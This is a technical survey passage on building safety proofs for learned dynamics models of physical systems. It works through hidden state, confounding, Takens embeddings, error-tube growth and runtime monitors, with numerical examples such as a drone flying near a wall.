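Luo and Perrault (2026), in *Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency*, constrain the model between observations by requiring one long step to lead to the same state as shorter steps covering the same time. On a simulated diffusion-reaction system, their model had an error of 0.009, compared with 0.014 for the next best method.

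The constraint alone cannot resolve aliasing, because a 9 hertz rotation and a 1 hertz rotation in the opposite direction both satisfy it. Luo and Perrault rely on the tendency of training to favour smooth dynamics with low velocities, which helps when the true motion is the slowest one that fits the samples. But if every recorded interval were a multiple of 0.1 seconds, this tendency would favour the 1 hertz rotation even when the true rotation was 9 hertz.

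### Different states, same measurement

A sensor can also give the same reading for different physical states, however fast it samples. For example, a sensor that measures only a pendulum's angle reads zero at the lowest point whether the pendulum is swinging left or right. If both directions are equally common, the best single prediction is that the pendulum will stay at the bottom, which never happens in the recordings.

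State aliasing occurs when different states produce the same measurements. *PriPG-RL* (2026) describes measurements with fewer numbers than the state as losing information in this way. Aliasing does not depend only on the number of readings, however. For example, a sensor that reports a robot joint's angle between 0 and 360 degrees gives the same reading after an extra full turn, even though the turn has wound up a cable.

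### A hidden quantity that persists

A simple system shows how such errors build up. Let

x′ = 0.9x + 0.2h,

where h is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the engineer does not record it. It could represent wind from one side or the other. The best model that uses only x is g(x) = 0.9x, and its error is exactly 0.2 at every point. Samples at the same x show two different next states, so the premise of the Lipschitz bound that f is a function of the recorded input fails. An ensemble would not signal missing data either, because all its networks would correctly learn the average.

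A model that also predicts a variance would represent h as noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. That is right for one step, but the accuracy of longer predictions depends on whether h changes. The table compares the effect of a constant h with the spread the model predicts if it treats h as independent noise at every step.

| Steps | Offset if h stays constant | Predicted standard deviation if h is fresh noise |
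|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 0.46 |

When h is constant, every error has the same sign, so the offset after n steps is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9), which reaches 1.76 after 20 steps in every run. If h changed independently at random at every step, the errors would partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the offset would be only 0.2 × √((1 − 0.81ⁿ)/(1 − 0.81)). An offset of 1.76 after 20 steps would then require 20 equal values of h in a row, which has a probability of about one in 500,000.

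The engineer can account for this with a worst-case proof that assumes only that the error is at most 0.2 at each step. The error tube then has a radius of 1.76 after 20 steps, which covers both values of h. But the engineer has to be sure that h never goes beyond ±1, and recordings from calm days are little evidence of how large h gets in a storm.

The order of the errors can reveal a persistent hidden quantity. In the example, all the residuals from a run have the same sign, whereas independent noise at each step would produce a mixture of signs. Training procedures usually shuffle the transitions, which hides this pattern if engineers examine the errors only afterwards.

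Small hidden changes can have large effects. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) varied wind, gravity and motor power in robot simulations without adding these quantities to the observations. Raising gravity by up to 7% reduced a controller's average reward on the one-legged Hopper from 2,678 to 1,474. The experiment measured the controller's performance, not a model's accuracy, but a learned model given the same observations would have no direct record of the change.

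When a hidden quantity changes independently at every step, a model can still learn the effect of the control input from more data. *DT²* (2026) uses such a test system, x′ = x + a + z, in which the action a lies between −1 and 1 and the hidden z has a standard deviation of 5. With its 100 transitions, a straight-line fit would estimate the action's effect with a standard error of about 0.87, against a true value of 1. With 10,000 transitions, the standard error would be about 0.09. This works because the actions were chosen without regard to z.

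### When a new controller changes the hidden mix

More data no longer help if the controller used during recording had information that the sensors did not capture. Suppose roads are dry or slippery equally often. Gentle braking slows a car by 3 metres per second on a dry road and by 1 on a slippery one. A human driver sees the road and brakes gently on 90% of dry roads but only 10% of slippery ones. The data contain the car's speed and the braking command, but not the condition of the road.

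In the recordings, 90% of gentle braking took place on dry roads, so the average slowdown is 2.8 metres per second. A new controller that cannot detect whether the road is slippery and always brakes gently will average only 2, because the mix of dry and slippery roads behind each command has changed. The speeds and commands may still be identical to those in the training data, and held-out recordings of the human driver will still confirm the figure of 2.8.

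Statisticians call a hidden quantity that affects both the action and the outcome a confounder. Let w be the hidden quantity and let π(u | x, w) be the probability that the recording controller chooses u. In the data, the probability of w after observing x and u is

P(w | x, u) = P(w | x) π(u | x, w) / Σ P(w̃ | x) π(u | x, w̃),

where the sum runs over all possible values w̃. If the new controller chooses u from x alone, the probability is simply P(w | x). *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) makes the same point about learning from past decisions, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) concludes that an ordinary learner recovers only an average model that depends on who collected the data.

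In *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, Jing and Nakahira (2025) simulated a car that had to obey a changing speed limit on a road whose slipperiness was hidden from the controller. The training data came from a simulated driver who braked harder when the road was more slippery. The controller was meant to keep the car within the limit for ten steps with a probability of at least 80%. An existing safety method that used probabilities from this data missed the target even when its own safety condition was satisfied.

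Jing and Nakahira's method met the target, but the simulation supplied an unbiased estimate of the long-term risk. Estimating that risk without bias from confounded data requires further assumptions. One option is to record an intermediate quantity that carries the action's entire effect and that the hidden variable does not directly influence. Their method also assumes that, given the visible state, slipperiness at one step is independent of its past values, but a real road often stays slippery for many steps, like the constant h above.

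They also distinguish their problem from the one that Lyapunov density models address. Keeping the visible state within the training distribution cannot prevent this shift, because the distribution of next states changes even when the visible state and action are the same.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that missing actions and hidden confounders are separate obstacles. Even if every action is common in the data, two systems can produce identical records but respond differently when a new controller chooses the action. For example, suppose a demonstrator secretly tosses a coin and presses a button only when it lands heads, and a lamp lights up when, and only when, the button is pressed. Either the button or a circuit that reads the coin could control the lamp. Even infinitely many recordings could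 not distinguish the two cases, but pressing the button after tails would. Yu constructs a family of two-action problems in which one informative intervention of this kind is enough to choose the best action, while no method that learns only from demonstrations can always do so.

A new controller can change how often each hidden value occurs at a given x, even if the actions of the controller used to collect the data did not depend on the hidden quantity. Suppose h = +1 in the earlier example means that a motor is hot. An aggressive controller may heat the motor and then return to the same values of x. If h is now +1 in 90% of cases, the model g(x) = 0.9x, which used to be right on average, predicts values that are too low by an average of 0.16.

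### Adding the past to the input

Past measurements can reveal hidden quantities. If h is constant, the last transition shows its value, since 0.2h = x(k) − 0.9x(k−1). Substituting this into the dynamics gives

x(k+1) = 1.9x(k) − 0.9x(k−1),

which predicts the next state exactly without a sensor for h. An error that was irreducible with one measurement disappears with two.

The formula is less useful if h can change. When h switches from +1 to −1, the model still uses the old value and its error is 0.4, twice that of the model without history. If h changes at random at every step, the history contains no information about the next value, and the error of 0.2 cannot be removed.

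Noise also limits how accurately h can be estimated from a short history. If each measurement of x has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the value of h calculated from two measurements has an error of about 0.67. A longer history averages out some of this noise, but the estimate then responds more slowly when h changes. The data also become sparser because the model has more inputs. For a Crazyflie with 12 state variables and four propeller speeds, using eight steps instead of one raises the number of input variables from 16 to 128.

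In *History-informed Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the use of past observations on simulated pendulums whose velocities were hidden. A Lagrangian neural network (LNN) learns functions for a system's energy and calculates the system's motion from them. Their version, HiLNN, also takes the last eight positions as input, estimates the current velocity from them, and adjusts the learned mass, potential energy and damping to suit the trajectory. The models predicted 32 steps (1.6 seconds) ahead. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted state.

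| Pendulum | LNN, average | HiLNN, average | LNN, step 32 | HiLNN, step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no friction | 0.279 | 0.103 | 0.483 | 0.271 |
| Fixed, with damping | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.149 | 0.018 |
| Length, mass and damping vary between trajectories | 0.960 | 0.061 | 2.483 | 0.193 |

HiLNN's advantage was largest when physical properties differed between trajectories, which a single fixed model cannot represent. Training the ordinary network on whole 32-step predictions hardly helped in that case. Its average error fell only to 0.894, so the longer training objective does not explain HiLNN's advantage.

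An engineer who chose a model by its one-step error would have chosen the wrong one. On the frictionless pendulum, the ordinary network's error after one step was 0.002, far below HiLNN's 0.061, but by step 8 HiLNN's error was lower.

The experiment was easier than many real applications. The simulator supplied true velocities as training targets, so velocity was hidden only when the model made predictions. The pendulums also had no control input, and their physical properties stayed constant during each trajectory. The results therefore do not show how well the method would perform if, for example, a motor failed halfway through a flight.

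### Takens' theorem and its conditions

How long a history is enough? Takens' embedding theorem gives an answer for some systems. Take a single measurement y and collect m values of it, separated by a delay τ:

[y(t), y(t − τ), …, y(t − (m − 1)τ)].

*PhyxMamba* (2025) states the theorem for a system whose state moves smoothly on a compact d-dimensional surface. If m is greater than 2d, then for a generic measurement these vectors form an embedding, meaning that different states give different vectors and the vectors preserve the shape of the original state space. The vector therefore determines the current state, and so the next measurement.

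A curve, which has dimension d = 1, shows where the number 2d comes from. If it crosses itself when drawn on paper, one point on the paper represents two points on the curve, and moving the curve slightly only shifts the crossing. In three dimensions, a slight movement separates the two strands. Three is the smallest whole number greater than 2d.

The number of measurements the theorem calls for is sufficient but often not necessary. With a constant h, the example above has two state variables, x and h, so the theorem calls for five measurements, but two are enough. *Dynamic models with p parameters are identified by 2p+1 random features* (2026) notes that sharper bounds use the dimension of the set the system eventually settles on, which can be much smaller than the number of state variables.

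The word "generic" excludes some measurements that engineers might use. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026) warns against measurements with symmetries that the system itself lacks. Suppose a wall stands to the right of a pendulum and a sensor measures only the height of the bob. Until the pendulum hits the wall, a swing to the left and its mirror image on the right produce the same heights, so no history of heights from before the impact can show which side the pendulum is on.

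The quality of the reconstruction is also highly sensitive to the delay τ (*Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, 2026). If τ equals the period of an oscillation, all the values in the vector are the same, which is temporal aliasing again. If τ is very short, the values are nearly the same and noise hides the differences. A common choice, which *PhyxMamba* uses, is the delay at the first local minimum of the average mutual information between the current and delayed values.

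The basic theorem covers systems without noise or control inputs. Researchers have extended it to random systems and systems with external forcing, but a model of a controlled machine generally needs past inputs as well as past measurements. If a controller has always calculated those inputs from the state, the records may still not be enough to separate the effect of the inputs from that of the state.

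Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a function from histories to next measurements exists. It does not establish how much data a network needs to learn that function, or how steep the function is. In the example with h, two histories that end at the same x but have opposite values of h differ by 0.44 in the previous measurement, so sensor noise of 0.5 would make them hard to tell apart.

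### Testing whether a history is long enough

Kennel, Brown and Abarbanel proposed a practical test in 1992, the method of false nearest neighbours. It looks for histories that seem close only because they are too short:

1. Choose a history length m and find the nearest neighbour of each recorded history.
2. Add one more measurement to both histories and see how far apart the new values are.
3. Divide this difference by the original distance. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 15, count the pair as false neighbours.
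4. Increase m until the share of false neighbours is close to zero.

Suppose one run passes through x = 0.500 with h = +1 and another through x = 0.501 with h = −1. With a history of one measurement, they are 0.001 apart. Their next states, 0.650 and 0.251, are about 400 times as far apart, so the two points are false neighbors. With two measurements, the histories are (0.333, 0.500) and (0.779, 0.501), which are no longer close.

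Noise can make close histories separate however long they are, so the share of false neighbours may never reach zero. Sparse data can make the test miss false neighbours, because the nearest neighbour is already so far away that the ratio stays small even if the history is too short. Kennel and colleagues therefore added a second check, which counts a pair as false if the new measurement puts its members too far apart relative to the overall spread of the data.

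A more serious limitation for a safety argument is that the test can find only ambiguities that occur in the recordings. If h was +1 throughout, one measurement predicts the next perfectly and there are no false neighbours. The test would then indicate that a single measurement is enough, but the model would fail as soon as h became −1.

### Repeated trials and added sensors

Engineers can test for hidden state by repeatedly returning the machine to the same recorded state, applying the same input, and comparing the next states. If the next states vary by more than sensor noise can explain, the recorded variables are incomplete or the system is random. Subtracting the variance of the sensor noise from the variance of the next states gives an estimate of the irreducible error for that state and input.

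In the example, ten repetitions with independent values of h would all give the same result with probability 1/512, but ten repetitions within a single run, where h stays constant, would always agree. The repetitions therefore have to cover the conditions that might matter, such as different days, battery levels and loads. Choosing the input at random in each trial also breaks any link between the input and the hidden quantity, which removes the confounding in the braking example.

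The trials show that something is missing but do not identify it. If the engineer suspects the battery or the road surface, a new sensor may turn the hidden quantity into an ordinary input, but its readings will be noisy. Suppose the noise in the measurement of h has a variance of 1, the same as h itself. Attenuation bias then halves the fitted effect of h, and the typical error of a linear model falls only from 0.2 to 0.14.

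Old recordings lack the new measurement, so the engineer has to collect data again. The new data must also cover combinations of the added quantity with the states and control inputs. For example, if every recorded flight began with a full battery and ended after two minutes, adding a battery sensor will be little help in predicting how the aircraft flies when the battery is nearly empty.

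## What support membership can contribute to a safety proof

Better sensors and richer recordings can make a learned model more accurate, but a safety proof still needs a bound on the error that remains, which the three-step argument in the background section lacked. A valid argument needs these premises:

1. The model error is at most ε at every state and control input in a region D.
2. The real system starts inside the error tube around its predicted trajectory, and the engineer has computed that tube using the same ε.
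3. For every trajectory the model may predict, the whole tube stays in D, together with the control inputs that the controller would choose there.
4. The tube contains no unsafe state.

It follows that the real system stays safe for as many steps as the tube covers.

The proof works one step at a time. The real state starts in the tube and therefore in D, where the model error is at most ε. The tube allows for an error of that size, so the next state is also in the tube, and the same reasoning covers each later step. The proof has to go step by step because the error bound holds only in D, and the bound is needed to show that the next state is in D.

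A safety proof can replace premise 1 with the background section's condition that the model's reachable sets contain those of the real system. If this condition holds for all admissible starting states and input sequences, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) requires, the proof only has to show that the model's reachable sets do not overlap the unsafe sets. Lützow and colleagues note that subsystem models that meet this condition can be combined into a model of the whole system that also meets it.

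Support membership helps only with premise 3. If the engineer takes D to be the region that the training data cover, then showing that the whole tube lies in that region establishes that the trajectories stay in D, but not that the error there is at most ε. Checking only the predicted trajectory is not enough, because the real state can be anywhere in the tube. The tube's width depends on ε, so without justifying ε, the engineer cannot even show that the real system will stay near the data.

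### How the error tube grows

Let e be the distance between the real state and the predicted one. Suppose that, with the controller running, one step of the model takes two states that are e apart to states at most 1.05e apart. The model error adds up to ε, so the largest possible distance after the step is

e′ = 1.05e + ε.

If e starts at 0, the radius of the tube after n steps is ε(1.05ⁿ − 1)/0.05. The table compares this radius with those for two other growth factors.

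| Growth factor per step | Radius after 20 steps | Radius after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12.8ε | 18.5ε |
| 1.00 | 20ε | 50ε |
| 1.05 | 33.1ε | 209ε |

With a factor of 0.95, the radius never exceeds 20ε, so a controller that pulls neighbouring trajectories together can support a proof over any number of steps. With a factor of 1.05, proofs over many steps soon become impossible. In every row the radius is proportional to ε, so an error bound three times too small gives a tube three times too narrow.

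Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, use the same kind of sum for a system with known dynamics, controlled by a neural network that imitates a slower controller. They choose the largest error they will allow and tighten the safety limits to account for it. Then they train the network, test it, and collect more data if it fails. Engineers can also set the error limit first when learning a dynamics model. With a growth factor of 1.05 and a safety margin of 1, ε must be at most 0.030 for a proof over 20 steps and at most 0.0048 for one over 50 steps.

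A bound that depends on location makes the tube grow faster, because a wider tube reaches further from the data. Chou and colleagues account for this by adding the tube's radius times the Lipschitz constant of the error to the error bound. For example, suppose this constant is 0.05, the error bound on the planned trajectory is 0.02, and feedback changes the control input by a negligible amount. The growth factor then rises from 1.05 to 1.10, and the radius after 20 steps rises from 0.66 to 1.15.

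### A correct proof with a wrong error bound

Suppose a drone has been recorded on calm days. The state x is its sideways distance in metres from a planned path, and the data cover the range from −2 to 2. The model, with the controller included, is x′ = 1.05x, and its error never exceeds 0.02 on the training or held-out data. A wall now stands 1 metre to one side of the path. If the drone starts on the path, the model predicts that x will stay at 0. With an error bound of ε = 0.02, the tube around this prediction extends at most 0.66 metres to either side over 20 steps, so the proof establishes that the drone will not hit the wall in that time. With ε = 0.06, the radius after 20 steps would be 1.98 metres, and the tube would extend past the wall.

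On the day of the flight, a steady wind changes the true dynamics to x′ = 1.05x + 0.06. The drone is outside the tube after one step. After 13 steps it would be 1.06 metres from its path, so it hits the wall. Without the wall, it would be 1.98 metres from its path after 20 steps, still within the range of the training data. A monitor that checks support membership would therefore never raise an alarm.

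The proof is correct. It shows that if the model error never exceeds 0.02, the drone stays within 0.66 metres of its path, and this implication holds even on a windy day. The engineer was wrong about ε, which depends on the drone and the weather, so even a computer check of every line of the proof would not have revealed the mistake.

### Four cases and three acceptance rules

A model can be inaccurate inside the support of its training data and accurate outside it. A rule that accepts predictions only inside the support can therefore accept inaccurate predictions and reject accurate ones.

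Accepting an inaccurate prediction inside the support gives false assurance. From that step on, the tube may no longer contain the real state, so the proof's conclusions about later steps are unreliable. The narrow bump from the background section and the windy flight are examples.

Rejecting an accurate prediction outside the support reduces the system's operating range. Usually the system then completes its task slowly or not at all, as when the simulated hopping robot stood still to remain within its training distribution. But the rejection can also be dangerous. If a car's recordings contain only gentle braking, a strict support rule would prevent it from braking hard, even when that is the only way to avoid a collision and simple physics predicts the effect well.

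The table shows how three rules handle the four cases. The middle rule accepts a prediction wherever the error bound is small enough, assuming the engineer has a valid bound.

| Case | Support alone | Valid error bound alone | Support and a tested error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, accurate | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Inside, inaccurate | accepts: false assurance | rejects | rejects if the tests reveal the error |
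| Outside, accurate | rejects: lost range | accepts if the bound is tight enough | rejects: lost range |
| Outside, inaccurate | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The middle rule looks best only because its bound is assumed valid in the table. A bound derived from known physics can be valid far from the data. Test flights provide evidence for a bound only in the conditions they covered, and applying it elsewhere can let inaccurate predictions through. Combining the bound with a support check prevents this by keeping the system within the tested conditions, so the check should use the support of the test data rather than the training data. If an engineer trained a model on fast and slow flights but tested it only on slow ones, the tests justify the bound only for slow flight.

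*Pixels to Proofs* gives some evidence on how these rules compare. In one simulated task, an arm had to carry a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. In another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. All the planners had to keep their predicted trajectories safe, and the table shows how often the actual trajectories were safe too.

| Planner | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| No further requirement | 25% | 78% |
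| Trajectory must stay in the in-domain region | 31% | 69% |
| Whole error tube must be safe and in the region | 94% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from about 35 trials, so the first two rows differ by only two or three trials in each task, and in opposite directions. Staying in the in-domain region made no clear difference by itself, but adding the error tube made a large difference. No planner used the tube without the region, so the experiment does not show how much the region adds to a tested error bound. In a third task, all three planners were safe in every trial.

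### What recent guarantees assume about model error

Some recent verification methods prove properties of the learned model and leave the user to account for the model's error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a method for computing sets guaranteed to contain every state that a neural model and controller can reach from a given box of starting states. The method took about 0.2 seconds to compute 100 steps for a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, and they suggest adding a calibrated error bound.

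A box of starting states is a poor substitute for a bound on model error. If errors grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, a starting uncertainty of 0.05 grows to only 0.13 after 20 steps, but a model error of 0.02 at every step can add up to 0.66. The starting uncertainty would have to be 0.25 to cover that.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses known equations of motion and replaces the camera with a learned network. The network generates the image the camera would take in each physical state, and the controller acts on that image. The method finds starting states from which this loop is certain to satisfy or violate a safety requirement. On a pole-balancing task, it left 8% of the starting states undecided, compared with 22% for a simpler way of dividing them up. These results apply only to the loop with generated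 images. Extending them to the real camera would require a bound on how differently the controller acts when it sees real images, but training makes that difference small only on average.

Other methods estimate the error from samples, and their guarantees depend on how engineers collect those samples. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use an error bound without any support check. During training, they repeatedly collect new trajectories with the latest controller and update the model. To verify the result, they use 1,000 trajectories to calibrate the width of the tube at each step, then check from 2,000 new starting states whether the tube avoids all unsafe states. If a fraction v of N starting states pass, their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

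(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

Here α is the miss rate of the conformal bound, and δ allows for the limited number of starting states. With their values of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is at most 0.83, even if all 2,000 starting states pass.

This guarantee assumes that the starting states in operation come from the same distribution as those in the tests. The theorem also assumes that the conformal bound holds with probability 1 − α from every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. A simpler calculation requires only the average guarantee. If all 2,000 tested starting states pass, we can be 95% confident that at least 97% of all starting states would pass. At most 10% of runs leave their tubes, so at least about 87% of runs are safe.

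On the pole-balancing task, the controller trained by Ma and colleagues had a strong guarantee for at least 50 steps, while no competing controller had a useful one beyond 20. In the drone tasks, two competing controllers also had long guarantees, but only because they had learned to keep the drones almost still.

The guarantee in *Pixels to Proofs* covers T steps and assumes that the model's scaled error at each step of closed-loop operation is exchangeable with the calibration errors. To limit the probability of leaving the tube during the run to δ, the method allows a miss rate of δ/T at each step. For 20 steps and δ = 0.1, that is 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 calibration transitions. The in-domain region does not appear in the theorem. *Pixels to Proofs* presents the region as a way to limit the mismatch with the calibration data, and supports exchangeability by collecting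 those data from runs with varied starting states and goals. The region restricts only the latent state, so it does not exclude an unfamiliar control input in a familiar state.

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) likewise uses random samples from the true system to calibrate a bound on f − g over a finite horizon, and the resulting guarantee holds on average. For models that include uncertainty sets, Lützow and colleagues cite methods that bound the probability that unseen data will fall outside the predicted sets.

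To prove premise 1 for every point in a region, an engineer needs guaranteed information about f. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) divides the region into boxes and approximates f in each box by a linear function with a guaranteed remainder. A verification program then searches the box for a point where the network might differ from f by more than ε. If it finds none, the bound holds throughout the box. If it finds one, the method computes the actual error there. If that error exceeds ε, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise the linear approximation was too coarse, and the method splits the box and tries again. In one test, the method certified 99.03% of the region and found 29 counterexamples.

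The method needs valid upper and lower linear bounds on f, which can come from f's equations or from a known Lipschitz constant. It does not use the training data's support. The method suits a network that replaces equations the engineer already trusts, perhaps because the network is easier to analyse. For a real machine, the engineer must also bound how far the machine departs from those equations.

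According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), an operator who lets a learned model control a machine accepts responsibility for the model's worst case. The paper distinguishes guarantees about what a model has learned from a certificate that bounds the error in a particular prediction. Operators need the certificate, but the evidence for it must come from tests when no trustworthy equations describe the machine.

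### Testing the error bound before operation

Flight tests with the final controller show whether the drone ever leaves its error tube. They test the model on the states and inputs that this controller actually produces, including any where the controller exploits the model's errors. If 300 independent flights all stay inside their tubes, then with 95% confidence, at most 1% of flights under the same conditions would leave them. But a fault that occurs on one flight in 1,000 has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 flights. Flights made only on calm days would also not show the effect of wind, however many there were.

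The same controller may apply nearly the same input every time it reaches a given state, so these flights may not reveal that the model omits the input. To check, the engineer can change the input slightly and compare the response with the prediction. In the linear example from the section on control inputs, the true dynamics are x′ = 1.2x + u, but the model x′ = 0.5x also fits the records. Raising u by 0.05 above its recorded value raises the true next state by 0.05 but leaves the prediction unchanged. If the sensors are accurate enough, this one trial refutes a claimed error bound of 0.02.

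A Crazyflie needs a separate test for each of its four propellers, because a model may respond correctly to three and not respond to the fourth. Tests with small input changes cannot show what happens with large ones, such as when a motor reaches its top speed. Some inputs are too dangerous to try on a real machine, such as the missing steering commands in the car experiment by Yu and colleagues.

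The repeated trials that can reveal hidden state also set a lower limit on ε. If two repetitions lead to next states that are 0.1 apart after allowing for sensor error, any single prediction must be at least 0.05 away from one of them, so a claimed bound of 0.02 is false for every model with these inputs. Repetition cannot reveal hidden quantities that stay constant. It also cannot detect a model that is wrong in the same way every time, unless the engineer compares the results with the prediction. At the narrow bump, all the repetitions would agree with one another even though the model was wrong by 0.3.

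### Comparing predictions with observations in operation

While the machine runs, a monitor can compare each observed state with the predicted one. If they differ by more than ε plus the largest possible effect of sensor error, premise 1 is false. On the windy flight, the first difference would be 0.06 metres, so with perfect sensors the monitor would raise an alarm after one step, 12 steps before the drone passed the position of the wall.

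Sensor error delays the alarm. If each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.03 metres, a valid model could differ from the observations by as much as 0.02 + 0.03 + 1.05 × 0.03, or about 0.08 metres, after one step, so a difference of 0.06 would not prove the model invalid. But the effect of the wind accumulates, so the monitor can compare the observations with predictions several steps ahead. After four steps, the difference is certain to be larger than a valid model could produce.

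An alarm is useful only if the drone has a safe response that does not rely on the model the monitor has just shown to be wrong. It also comes too late if a single step does the damage, as at the narrow bump, where the state breaks its limit before the monitor has an observation to compare with the prediction. A support check does not need the next state, so it can reject an unfamiliar action before the system takes it. A rule that combines the two can also use the monitor to catch model errors inside the support.

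Random noise can also cause false alarms, which become more likely over long runs. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent steps has a 63% chance of producing at least one. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem for barrier certificates, which are functions of the state that can prove safety if their expected change at each step satisfies a certain condition. The monitor accumulates evidence against this condition as the system runs and stops the run when the evidence crosses a limit. If the condition holds, the probability of an alarm at any time during the run is at most a chosen α. This bound does not guarantee that a real fault will trigger an alarm in time.

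In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with several models, each with its own safety proof, rather than relying on one until it fails. The controller may take only actions that are safe according to all the models not yet ruled out. After each step, monitors compare the observed change with what each model allows, and the system discards the models that do not fit. One version also favours actions likely to rule out models.

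The linear example shows how this could work if the state must stay between −1 and 1. The true model is x′ = 1.2x + u, and the two wrong ones are x′ = 0.5x and x′ = −0.2x − u. At x = 0.5, all three models predict that the recorded input of −0.35 leads to 0.25, so applying it rules out none of them. With an input of −0.30, they predict 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. All three outcomes are safe, and an accurate measurement of the next state rules out both wrong models.

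Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem assumes that at least one of the starting models is accurate. If none is, the system may discard them all, which leaves no guarantee. It may also keep a wrong model that has fitted every step so far and use its prediction for the next step.
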